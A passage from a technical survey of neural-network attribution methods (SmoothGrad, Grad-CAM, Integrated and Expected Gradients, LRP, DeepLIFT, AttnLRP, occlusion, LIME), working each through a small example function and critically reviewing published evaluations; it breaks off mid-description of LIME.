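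Averaging the gradients over noisy copies of an input gives the same result as averaging the network's outputs over those copies and then taking the gradient. SmoothGrad therefore describes a smoothed version of the network. Whether this is more faithful than the original gradient depends on the size of the input change being considered. The original gradient fluctuates but is correct for tiny changes, and Smilkov and colleagues accept that the scattered pixels it highlights may be central to the network's decision. For changes large enough to see, the average is probably the better guide. Their evidence does not establish which is more faithful, because they judged 200 images by eye, which tests clarity and plausibility.

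SmoothGrad does little to fix saturation. In the running example, noise with σ = 0.15 brings x1 + x2 below 1 in only about one in a million noisy copies, so the scores for x1 and x2 stay almost at 0. With σ = 1 the scores rise to 0.24, but noise that strong would make a photograph unrecognizable.

Even moderate noise pushes some pixel values outside the valid range, making those pixels darker than black or brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise left in SmoothGrad heatmaps to these values, and puts the proportion at up to 12.62%.

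### Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Guided Backpropagation produces cleaner heatmaps by changing the backward pass. An ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the neuron was active. Guided Backpropagation also blocks negative signals, so only neurons that raise the output contribute to the heatmap. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which introduced the method, notes that the result is not a true gradient.

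One consequence is that the scores depend on how someone has built the network. For the running example, Guided Backpropagation gives (0, 0, 0.5). But for non-negative inputs, one can write the same function as

max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.5·x3

The true gradient at (1, 1, 1) is still (0, 0, 0.5), because the first two terms cancel. Guided Backpropagation discards the second term's negative signal and gives (1, 1, 0.5). It therefore lacks implementation invariance, which *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defines as the requirement that attributions depend only on the function a network computes. SmoothGrad and the other methods in the table have this property.

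Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. That layer consists of feature maps, each a coarse grid showing where the network detected some pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient over each map A_k to get a weight w_k, and then combine the maps:

heatmap = max(0, w1·A1 + w2·A2 + …)

Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Its heatmap shows only evidence in favour of the class, on a 14 by 14 grid for VGG-16. Guided Grad-CAM restores the detail by multiplying the enlarged heatmap by the output of Guided Backpropagation. When Selvaraju and colleagues used heatmaps to draw boxes around objects, the error rate was 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.1% for plain gradients. The lower error is evidence that Grad-CAM's heatmaps are plausible, not that they are faithful.

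### Integrating from a reference input

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by including the part of the input space where the function was still rising. Written as an integral over the line from the reference x′ to the input x, the score is

a_i = (x_i − x′_i)·∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α·(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the running example, the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) consists of the points (α, α, α). The sum x1 + x2 equals 2α there, so the derivative for x1 is 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 afterwards:

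a1 = (1 − 0)·(∫ from 0 to 1/2 of 1 dα + ∫ from 1/2 to 1 of 0 dα) = 0.5

The calculation for x2 is identical. The derivative for x3 is 0.5 along the whole path, so a3 is also 0.5. The scores add up to 1.5, the whole difference in output. They always add up to this difference because the change in a function along a path is the integral of its gradient times the movement, and the method splits that integral by feature.

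Software replaces the integral with a sum over equally spaced points. With 20 steps in the example, the derivative for x1 is 1 at nine of the points, so the scores are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.5, which total 1.4. With 100 steps the total is 1.48. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise checking the total and adding steps if the error is too large.

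"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports a case in which Integrated Gradients scores revealed a property of a network that could be checked independently by examining its architecture. The network predicts the activity of molecules, and several atoms had identical scores despite having different neighbours. The architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically.

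In Integrated Gradients, the scores for saturated features come entirely from the early part of the line from the reference to the input. For a photograph and a black reference, that part consists of very dark versions of the photograph, which are unlike most training images. The method therefore avoids the flat region around the input by relying on the network's behaviour at inputs where that behaviour may be less meaningful.

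### What the reference leaves out

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input that contains no signal and has an output near zero. An output near zero is not enough on its own. For example, one can imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but the attribution would then include traces of the altered picture. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the reference for photographs and note that an image of random noise would also qualify.

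With a black reference, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of 0, because each score contains the factor x_i − x′_i. If a network recognizes a black ball on a white background, the ball's pixels all score 0, however much the network relies on them. Gradient times input also gives a score of 0 to any pixel whose colour is stored as zero, which is mid-grey if pixel values run from −1 to 1.

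Expected Gradients avoids favouring one colour by averaging over many references. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, draw both the reference and the position on the line at random:

a_i = average of (x_i − x′_i)·∂f(x′ + α·(x − x′))/∂x_i, with x′ from the data and α between 0 and 1

Each draw costs one gradient pass. On average, the scores add up to the output minus the mean output over the references.

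If the references in the running example are the eight combinations of 0 and 1, all equally likely, x1 gets 0.5 from each of the two references where x1 and x2 are both 0. It gets nothing from the other six, because either x1 already equals 1 or x2 alone has saturated the function. The average is therefore 0.125 for x1, and by symmetry for x2. Feature x3 gets 0.5 from each of the four references where it is 0, for an average of 0.25. The total of 0.5 is correct, because the mean output over the eight references is 1. The three features tied when the only reference was (0, 0, 0), but now x3 scores twice as high as each of the others.

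Erion and colleagues compared the methods on 18 measures that keep or remove features in synthetic data. Expected Gradients beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of them, mostly by a few percent. On one typical measure, the scores were 3.73 for Expected Gradients, 3.67 for Integrated Gradients, 0.10 for the plain gradient and 0.03 for a random ranking. The gradient's poor result is unsurprising because that measure keeps features with positive scores, and the gradient's sign does not show whether a feature raised the output. On a measure that ignores signs, the gradient scored 0.84, against 0.91 for Expected Gradients and 0.59 for random. Their significance test overstates the evidence because it treats the 18 measures as independent, although many differ only in what replaces a removed feature.

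Erion and colleagues designed the method for use during training, where they penalized networks for having uneven heatmaps. One random draw per image was enough because the errors average out over many images. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found that training with a single draw was still less effective than training with a method that satisfies the axioms exactly. The penalty also changes the network, so the smoother heatmap describes a different network from the one trained without it. On CIFAR-10 images, the penalty lowered the accuracy of Erion and colleagues' network from 93% to 85%.

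### What the path can change

The path from the reference to the input does not have to be a straight line. Sarpong and Commey treat the reference and the path as separate choices, and the two have different effects in the running example. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 first, then x2, then x3, gives scores of (1, 0, 0.5), while raising x2 first gives (0, 1, 0.5). The total stays at 1.5 and x3 always gets 0.5, so the path affects only the split of one unit of credit between x1 and x2.

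Kavak and Wachinger (2026) argue in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that changing the path between two fixed endpoints can only move credit among features that interact. Completeness fixes the total for those endpoints, so a new path that raises one feature's score must lower the combined score of the others. If a feature's effect does not depend on the other features, the output's derivative with respect to it depends only on its own value, so its score is the same along every path.

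Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line on grounds of symmetry. It is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role and have the same values. Averaging over several paths can also satisfy this condition, but may give different scores. For the function min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3), with zeros as the reference, the straight line gives all the credit to x1, because x1 is smaller throughout. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can change, as Shapley values do, gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

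### Do curved paths improve the scores?

Several recent methods use image generators to build a curved path from random noise to the photograph, so that the intermediate images look more natural than darkened photographs. Their developers reported large improvements over Integrated Gradients with a black reference. Kavak and Wachinger argue that these comparisons simultaneously changed the kind of reference, whether the reference was matched to the individual image, and the shape of the path.

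They tested the three separately. They compared 15 methods on ImageNet photographs, pictures of pets and pictures of flowers, using a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (PVT-v2-B2). They used 1,000 to 1,480 correctly classified images for each combination of dataset and network. Five of their nine metrics concern faithfulness: deletion AUC, insertion AUC and three correlations between attribution scores and changes in the output. Three others measure whether the highest scores fall on the object, and the last measures how much the heatmap changes when the target class changes.

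For the generative methods, they ran each generator backwards to find the noise that corresponds to a photograph. They then straightened the path while keeping that noise as the reference, swapped the noise between photographs, and replaced it with ordinary Gaussian noise, which needs no generator. The table gives averages over the six combinations of dataset and network.

| Reference | Path | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) |
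|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Straight | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Image's own noise, flow generator | Curved | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| Image's own noise, flow generator | Straight | 0.137 | 0.333 |
| Another image's noise, flow generator | Straight | 0.125 | 0.342 |
| Image's own noise, diffusion generator | Curved | 0.156 | 0.320 |
| Image's own noise, diffusion generator | Straight | 0.137 | 0.334 |
| Another image's noise, diffusion generator | Straight | 0.127 | 0.342 |
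| One Gaussian noise image | Straight | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| One Gaussian noise image | 16 random paths | 0.099 | 0.417 |
| 16 Gaussian noise images | Straight | 0.090 | 0.458 |

Most of the improvement over the black image comes from using noise as the reference. Straightening the path improved both metrics for the diffusion generator but made almost no difference to them for the flow generator. Matching the noise to the image did not help, since swapping the noise lowered the deletion AUC (lower is better) in all 12 combinations of dataset, network and generator.

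The evidence against curved paths is less uniform across all nine metrics. For the diffusion generator, the straight path was significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. For the flow generator, it was better in 10 and worse in 13, including all six comparisons on one correlation metric. So curved paths sometimes help, but not consistently.

Kavak and Wachinger also criticize individual generative methods. DiffIG uses a guide trained to predict nearly the same insertion and deletion score on which the method is later evaluated. Switching the guide off preserved 96% to 99% of that score, which suggests that most of it came from averaging over many paths. DDPath leaves out the distance moved at each step and returns an average gradient. For the function f(x) = x, it gives a score of 1 whatever the input, which is the input's coefficient rather than the contribution DDPath is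 supposed to measure.

Averaging over 16 Gaussian references, which Kavak and Wachinger call Expected Gaussian IG, ranked first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two. It had the lowest deletion AUC in all six combinations of dataset and network. But it needs about 1,600 gradient passes per image, while the generative methods need about 100 plus the computation to run the generator. Using a single Gaussian reference makes the comparison fairer and narrows the gap in deletion AUC from 0.046 (0.090 against 0.136) to 0.009 (0.127 against 0.136).

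At the full budget, averaging over references beat averaging over random paths in 40 of 48 comparisons. With a budget of about 100 passes, nine random paths with 11 steps each achieved a deletion AUC of 0.114, better than one straight line with 100 steps, but did worse on some other metrics. Kavak and Wachinger did not test nine references with 11 steps each, so it is unclear which kind of averaging is better at this smaller budget.

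The object-based metrics deserve less weight. On ResNet-50, the highest-scoring pixel of Guided Grad-CAM fell on the object 91% of the time, more often than for any other method. Yet its attribution scores had almost no correlation with the changes in output when pixels were replaced, and its heatmaps for two different classes were usually very similar.

The comparison also has no random ranking as a control and leaves out methods that build their paths inside a generator's compressed representation of images. More importantly, all five faithfulness metrics replace pixels with the average colour of the training images. Kavak and Wachinger chose this colour to avoid favouring methods with a black reference, but it may favour their own. On their scale from −1 to 1, the average ImageNet colour is about −0.03 for red, −0.09 for green and −0.19 for blue, which is closer to the average of their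 Gaussian noise (0) than to black (−1). In a linear model, replacing a pixel changes the output by its coefficient times its distance from the replacement colour, so these metrics favour methods that measure contributions from a similar colour.

The results for gradient times input fit this suspicion. Its implicit reference is mid-grey on the same scale. With a single gradient pass, it achieved a deletion AUC of 0.199, much better than the 0.264 that Integrated Gradients reached with a black reference and 100 steps. The match in colour cannot explain all the results, because the Gaussian references also did well on the four metrics that replace no pixels. Repeating the removal tests with black as the replacement colour would show how much of the advantage depends on the match.

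## Relevance-based methods

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients deal with noise and saturation by averaging the gradient over many inputs. Relevance-based methods change the backward pass instead, so they usually need to run it only once. The best known is Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015.

### How LRP divides the output

LRP first runs the network forward and records every neuron's activation. It then sets the relevance of the chosen class's output neuron to the logit and works backwards one layer at a time. A ReLU neuron j computes

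z_j = x_1·w_1j + x_2·w_2j + … + b_j and x_j = max(0, z_j)

where the x_i are the activations in the layer below, the w_ij are weights and b_j is the neuron's constant term, or bias. The basic rule splits the neuron's relevance R_j among its inputs in proportion to what each one added to z_j:

R_i←j = R_j·(x_i·w_ij / z_j)

Most neurons feed into several neurons in the layer above, so a neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it gets from all of them. The relevance that reaches the input layer is the attribution.

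Suppose a neuron has no bias and a relevance of 6, and its two inputs add 2 and 1 to z_j. The inputs then get relevance shares of 4 and 2. If the second input subtracts 1 instead, z_j is 1 and the shares become 12 and −6. The shares sum to 6 in both cases, as conservation requires. Bach and colleagues define LRP as any way of passing relevance back that satisfies conservation, so LRP is a family of rules.

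### The epsilon and alpha-beta rules

The basic rule becomes unstable when a neuron's positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. If they add 100 and −99, a neuron with a relevance of 1 passes on 100 and −99. The epsilon rule limits this by making the denominator larger:

R_i←j = R_j·x_i·w_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j))

With ε = 1, the shares shrink to 50 and −49.5, and half of the neuron's relevance disappears. The rule is more stable but conserves less relevance. A neuron with a large z_j loses almost none, so the rule mostly reduces the relevance passed through neurons whose inputs are weak or cancel each other out.

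The alpha-beta rule avoids the near-cancellation by handling positive and negative terms separately. Writing p_ij for the positive part of x_i·w_ij and n_ij for the negative part, it sets

R_i←j = R_j·(α·p_ij / Σp_ij − β·n_ij / Σn_ij), with α − β = 1

where each sum runs over all the neuron's inputs. In the example, α = 1 and β = 0 gives shares of 1 and 0, while α = 2 and β = 1 gives 2 and −1. (Bach and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign and require α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign.)

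Setting β to 0 makes heatmaps smooth, but if the logit is positive, they cannot show evidence against the class. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) favour α = 2 and β = 1 for many networks, partly because the heatmaps are sharp and look good. The clarity of the heatmaps does not establish which setting is more faithful.

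### Why the basic rule equals gradient times input

In a ReLU network, the basic rule is gradient times input under another name. To see why, suppose that the relevance of every neuron in some layer is its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to it:

R_j = x_j·c_j, where c_j = ∂f/∂x_j

This is true of the output neuron, whose relevance is f and whose derivative is 1. A neuron i in the layer below then gets

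R_i = Σ_j (x_i·w_ij / z_j)·x_j·c_j

If neuron j is active, x_j equals z_j and the two cancel, leaving x_i·w_ij·c_j. If it is inactive, x_j is 0 and the term vanishes. By the chain rule, what remains is

R_i = x_i·(sum of w_ij·c_j over active neurons j) = x_i·∂f/∂x_i

This has the same form as the relevance one layer up, so the same argument applies at each layer down to the input. As ε approaches 0, the epsilon rule gives the same result. *Not Just a Black Box* was the first paper to point out the equivalence.

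The derivation allows biases, provided that z_j in the denominator includes them, but relevance is then not conserved. The inputs of neuron j receive only the fraction 1 − b_j/z_j of its relevance, and the bias absorbs the rest, which is b_j·c_j for an active neuron. Over all neurons, these bias terms add up to the intercept b_P of the local linear piece, f(x) = w_P·x + b_P. Gradient times input also leaves out this intercept.

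Without biases, b_P is 0, so the basic rule both equals gradient times input and conserves relevance. Accounts of LRP often cover only this case. For instance, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) define a ReLU network as one without biases before discussing the equivalence in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. Most real networks have biases. Leaving b_j out of the denominator can restore conservation, but z_j then no longer cancels and the scores generally stop matching gradient times input.

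### Conserving relevance can make the scores worse

In the running example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) + 0.5·x3, the output neuron adds 0.5·x3 to a bias of 1 and subtracts the activation of a hidden neuron. That activation is 0 at (1, 1, 1), so the output of 1.5 consists of 1 from the bias and 0.5 from x3.

If the denominator includes the bias, x3 receives a third of the relevance, which gives scores of (0, 0, 0.5), and the bias receives the other 1.0. If the denominator excludes the bias, x3 receives the whole 1.5 because it is the only input with a non-zero term. The resulting scores, (0, 0, 1.5), sum exactly to the total relevance, but they are badly misleading because removing x3 never lowers the output by more than 0.5, whatever x1 and x2 are.

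Like Guided Backpropagation, LRP can give different scores for the rewritten version of the same function, max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.5·x3. The table compares the two versions.

| Rule | Original version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule, biases counted | (0, 0, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| Basic rule, biases left out | (0, 0, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| α = 1 and β = 0, biases left out | (0, 0, 1.5) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.3) |

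Only the first row is the same for both versions, because LRP reduces to a gradient only in that row. The rewritten version gives the sensible-looking (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) because its only bias is in a hidden neuron that lowers the output, rather than in the output neuron. A reader could not tell from a heatmap which of these two situations applies.

### Why practitioners mix rules

Using the basic rule in every layer would reproduce the noise of gradient times input, so practitioners usually vary the rule by layer. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, describes the usual recipe for image classifiers. They apply the epsilon rule to the fully connected layers at the top, where it removes weak and contradictory signals. They argue that the positive and negative effects of individual pixels are hard to separate in the convolutional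 layers below, so they prefer rules that favour positive terms there.

Two of these are the alpha-beta rule with β = 0 and the gamma rule, which adds γ times each positive weight to that weight. With γ = 0, the gamma rule is the same as the basic rule, and as γ grows very large, it approaches the alpha-beta rule with β = 0. The first layer may need its own rule, because pixels can be negative or have fixed limits. Max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several activations, pass all their relevance to the largest input. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses a similar combination of rules for tissue images, with ε = 1 in the classification layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers.

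The evidence for favouring positive terms is mixed. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) reports removal tests that replaced pixels with random colours in 5,000 images from each of three collections. On CIFAR-10, the area under the curve (lower is better) was 37.1 for the epsilon rule with ε = 0.01 and 56.1 for the alpha-beta rule with β = 1. On ImageNet and MIT Places, the alpha-beta rule with β = 0 did worst of the five settings tested, and the epsilon rule with ε = 1 did best.

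These tests show that a rule with a reasonable motivation can still rank pixels poorly. They applied one rule to all the basic layers, so they do not show that mixing rules across layers works badly. The choice of ε also matters, since ε = 100 did worse than ε = 1 on both larger datasets.

A 2019 overview of LRP advises users to inspect the network's layers and "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". Sixt and Landgraf quote this advice as a sign that the choice of rule is arbitrary. Following it risks favoring clear and plausible explanations over faithful ones. Since the rules can change the scores completely, a claim that LRP is faithful means little unless it specifies the rules used.

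### Deep Taylor decomposition

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) shows how to derive the rules from Taylor's theorem instead of inventing them. The theorem gives a linear approximation of a function near a chosen point. This approximation works badly for a whole deep network, because the gradient is noisy and a suitable reference input is hard to find, so deep Taylor decomposition applies it to one neuron at a time.

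Assume that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant, R_j = x_j·c_j. Now choose a root point, meaning a set of input values x̃_i at which the neuron's activation just reaches zero. The neuron is linear between the root point and its actual inputs, so each input's share is

R_i←j = w_ij·c_j·(x_i − x̃_i)

Different root points give different rules. Suppose a neuron has inputs 3 and 1, weights 1 and −1, no bias and c_j = 1, so that its activation and relevance are both 2. Lowering only the first input, from 3 to 1, brings the activation to 0, and that input gets the whole relevance of 2, as under the alpha-beta rule with β = 0. If both inputs shrink in proportion, the activation reaches 0 only when both inputs do, and the shares are 3 and −1, as under the basic rule.

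The propagation can continue to the next layer down only if c_i is also roughly constant there. Samek, Montavon and colleagues argue that it is, because any one activation affects c_i only through two nested sums and so has little influence on it. This is an approximation, and they give no bound on its error.

Sixt and Landgraf argue that the theory fails even by its own criteria. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, and they prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge that region. They then computed root points for 1,000 random inputs to an untrained network with three layers of ten neurons. For every rule they tried, some root points fell outside the region. Some root points left the network's output unchanged, so expanding around them could not explain why the output was above zero. One small untrained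 network is enough to disprove a guarantee, but it does not show how large the errors are in practice.

Their second objection concerns how root points are chosen. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root point, which the theory was supposed to improve on. If they move with the input, the derivative of the root point enters the scores of the layer below. Nothing in the theory restricts that derivative, so a suitable choice of root points could justify any heatmap, and they conclude that "a theory under which anything can be justified is clearly insufficient."

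Both objections are convincing criticisms of the derivation, so it cannot count as evidence that the scores are faithful. A rule can still produce faithful scores without a sound derivation.

### Heatmaps that barely depend on the class

Some LRP heatmaps hardly change when the target class changes. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) traced this to rules that pass on only positive shares of relevance. For example, in a network with two neurons per layer, A and B, each neuron might pass 60% of its relevance to its counterpart in the layer below and 40% to the other neuron. If all the relevance starts at A, the split between A and B is 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. If it all starts at B, the figures are reversed, so after a few layers the split is almost the same wherever the relevance started.

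The same thing happens in large networks under the alpha-beta rule with β = 0. Changing the class then mainly changes the overall size of the scores, and people usually rescale heatmaps before looking at them.

Sixt and Landgraf tested this on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. Earlier work had found that the β = 0 rule highlighted the object a question was about particularly well. They trained a similar network to 93.47% accuracy and compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer and for a different question. The heatmaps changed visibly for a different question but not for a wrong answer. The network combines the question with the image features before its final layers, so the heatmaps could highlight the right object without reflecting how those layers reached the answer.

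Mixing rules helps because the basic or epsilon rule in the top layers lets the class affect the scores, but the improvement is limited if the convolutional layers still use β = 0. Sixt and Landgraf point out that when the last convolutional layer is an 8 by 8 grid, the class can only brighten or darken a fixed pattern within each cell.

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, present a related property as a strength. They prove that the range of alpha-beta scores has a limit that does not depend on the size of the network's weights. This makes it easier to average scores over noisy copies of an input, and they say it explains why randomizing the weights of the upper layers changes LRP heatmaps little. That insensitivity is a concern if the heatmaps are meant to reflect what those layers do.

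The limit is also loose unless β is 0. For n layers and a positive β, it is 2^(n−1)·(1 + 2β)·(1 + β)^(n−1), which is about 3.2 billion for 16 layers and β = 1. Binder is one of LRP's inventors, and the paper acknowledges that LRP's high scores on faithfulness tests are still poorly understood.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, also passes scores back layer by layer, but it explains the difference from a reference input instead of the output itself. It runs the network on both inputs and records how much each neuron changes. Write Δ for a value at the input minus its value at the reference. A neuron's bias is the same in both runs, so it drops out:

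Δz_j = Δx_1·w_1j + Δx_2·w_2j + …

DeepLIFT's main rule multiplies by the average slope of the ReLU between the reference run and the input run, Δx_j / Δz_j, whereas a gradient multiplies by the slope at the input, which is 0 or 1. With this rule, the scores always satisfy completeness, and no relevance is lost to biases.

In the running example, with (0, 0, 0) as the reference, the hidden neuron max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) goes from 1 to 0 while its z goes from 1 to −1, so its average slope is −1/−2 = 0.5. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 changes z by −1, which counts as a change of −0.5 in the neuron. The output subtracts the neuron, so x1 scores +0.5. The same calculation gives x2 a score of +0.5, and x3 scores its usual 0.5, so the attribution is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

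DeepLIFT gets the same result here as Integrated Gradients, but with one backward pass instead of 20 to 300. It also avoids the sudden jump in gradient times input. For a neuron that outputs max(0, x − 10), with a reference of x = 0, DeepLIFT gives a score of 0.01 at x = 10.01, while gradient times input gives 10.01.

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients can disagree when a network applies several nonlinear neurons in sequence, because DeepLIFT averages the slope of each neuron separately. For non-negative inputs, max(0, x1 − 1 − x2) and max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − x2) are the same function. At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for the first version and (2, −1) for the second, while Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT therefore lacks implementation invariance, as do most forms of LRP.

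Shrikumar and colleagues propose a second rule, RevealCancel, which considers a neuron's positive and negative changes separately, in both orders. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), written as x1 − max(0, x1 − x2), the main rule gives all the credit to x1, as Integrated Gradients does. RevealCancel gives each feature 0.5, which matches the Shapley values.

### Attention and normalization

LRP's original rules assume that a neuron applies a simple function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain three operations that do not fit this pattern. An attention layer computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying activations called queries and keys. A softmax turns the scores into weights, which the layer uses to average further activations, called values. Normalization layers rescale the activations. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024)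 adapted LRP to these operations in *AttnLRP*.

Multiplication is a problem for attribution because the whole result depends on each factor. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the product is 2, but gradient times input gives each factor a score of 2, for a total of 4. AttnLRP gives each factor half of the relevance, which is 1.

A softmax output is not a sum of terms from its inputs, because every score affects every weight. AttnLRP uses a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual scores. If a_i is a score, s_i the resulting weight and r_i the relevance arriving at that weight, the score gets

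R_i = a_i·(r_i − s_i·(r_1 + r_2 + …))

For scores of 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight receives a relevance of 1, the first score gets 0.27 and the second gets 0. The other 0.73 stays in the constant term of the expansion, similar to the way a bias absorbs relevance. The formula also uses zero as an implicit reference, so adding 10 to both scores changes the relevances to about 2.96 and −2.69, even though the weights stay the same.

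An older alternative, the AH-rule of Ali and colleagues (2022), treats the attention weights as constants. All the relevance therefore goes to the values, and the scores do not reflect why the model attended to some tokens more than others.

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the activations leaves the result essentially unchanged, so gradient times input gives scores that add up to almost zero across the layer, however much relevance enters it. AttnLRP instead passes each activation's relevance unchanged through the rescaling step. Binder, Montavon and colleagues had found that a similar shortcut was not the best choice for an older type of normalization. On CIFAR-10 with the epsilon rule, using a Taylor expansion instead lowered the area under the removal curve from 37.1 to 35.5.

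AttnLRP needs a rule for every operation in a model, so it requires access to the model's internals and new work for each new architecture. Researchers already use it on large models. For example, *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) uses it to study answers that contradict an image or recording.

### A comparison on single-cell models

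LRP did well in the first removal tests on photographs and has since come first in a comparison on transformers that biologists use. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained on gene activity in individual cells. Cell2Sentence lists a cell's most active genes in order of activity and feeds the list to a language model. scGPT combines each gene's name with its level of activity. The researchers left these networks unchanged and trained a linear classifier on top of each to predict cell type.

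The evaluation removed inputs in order of attribution score, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and recorded the logit of the predicted class. The faithfulness score is the area under the first logit curve minus the area under the second. A higher score is better, and a random ranking scored within 0.013 of zero on every model.

| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT Blood |
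|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with AttnLRP's attention rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| LRP with the AH-rule | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |

Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, regardless of which output is being explained. Both versions of LRP beat every other method on all three models. Their lead over Integrated Gradients is small on Pythia and very large on the other two. Gradient times input did worse than random on both Cell2Sentence models, which suggests that LRP's special rules for attention and normalization account for much of its success.

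The comparison favours LRP in one respect, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose the combination of LRP rules for each model using the same score they used to compare methods, but report only one version of Integrated Gradients, whose results can depend heavily on the reference input. This selection may have inflated LRP's scores, but it is unlikely to explain gaps as large as those on Gemma2 and scGPT. Neither set of attention rules was best throughout, so the result supports LRP as a family more than it supports AttnLRP in particular.

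A second experiment used simulated cells with 128 genes, for which the researchers knew which genes regulated which. They trained a network to predict the effect of altering one gene. Removing the input that identifies the altered gene lowered the correlation between predicted and actual changes from 0.506 to 0.035. The relevance that LRP assigned to this input closely tracked how much removing it changed the network's output, with a rank correlation of 0.814. The two sets of attention rules produced similar rankings here, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 in two versions of the analysis.

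The scores were much less informative about the regulatory network. The researchers assumed that a biologist would know the regulators of only the six most strongly affected genes. Under this assumption, LRP recovered known links far better than a control that chose target genes at random. It did no better than chance against a stricter control, in which the researchers rewired the network but kept each gene's number of incoming and outgoing links. LRP had picked out the genes that responded most, but had not distinguished the altered gene's direct targets from the rest.

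## Perturbation-based methods

Perturbation-based methods need only a network's outputs for altered inputs, whereas relevance propagation needs access to every layer. They therefore work on any model, including one that an outside auditor can only query. Their drawback is that one explanation can take hundreds or thousands of model calls.

A mask is a list z = (z1, …, zd) in which 1 keeps a feature and 0 replaces it. In the running example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) + 0.5·x3, a masked feature takes the value 0. The example has three features, so there are eight possible masks.

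### Occlusion

Occlusion masks one feature or patch at a time and scores it by how far the output falls. For the input (1, 1, 1):

a1 = f(1, 1, 1) − f(0, 1, 1) = 1.5 − 1.5 = 0

a2 = f(1, 1, 1) − f(1, 0, 1) = 1.5 − 1.5 = 0

a3 = f(1, 1, 1) − f(1, 1, 0) = 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5

The scores (0, 0, 0.5) correctly give the effect of removing each feature alone but, like the gradient's scores, they miss the joint effect of x1 and x2. The same problem could occur with a photograph of two dogs, because hiding either dog leaves the other in view.

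Occlusion takes one model call for the original input and one for each patch. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) gives the total as 1 + (L/w)² for an image L pixels wide and non-overlapping patches w pixels wide. A 224-pixel image therefore takes 197 calls with 16-pixel patches and 50,177 with single pixels. Larger patches require fewer calls but cannot show which part of a patch mattered.

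### LIME

LIME masks several features at once and fits a linear model to the outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, mask text by deleting words. For photographs, they first divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and then grey some of them out. LIME draws random masks, runs the model on each masked input and chooses the surrogate

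g(z) = b + a1·z1 + … + ad·zd

that minimizes the weighted squared error

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

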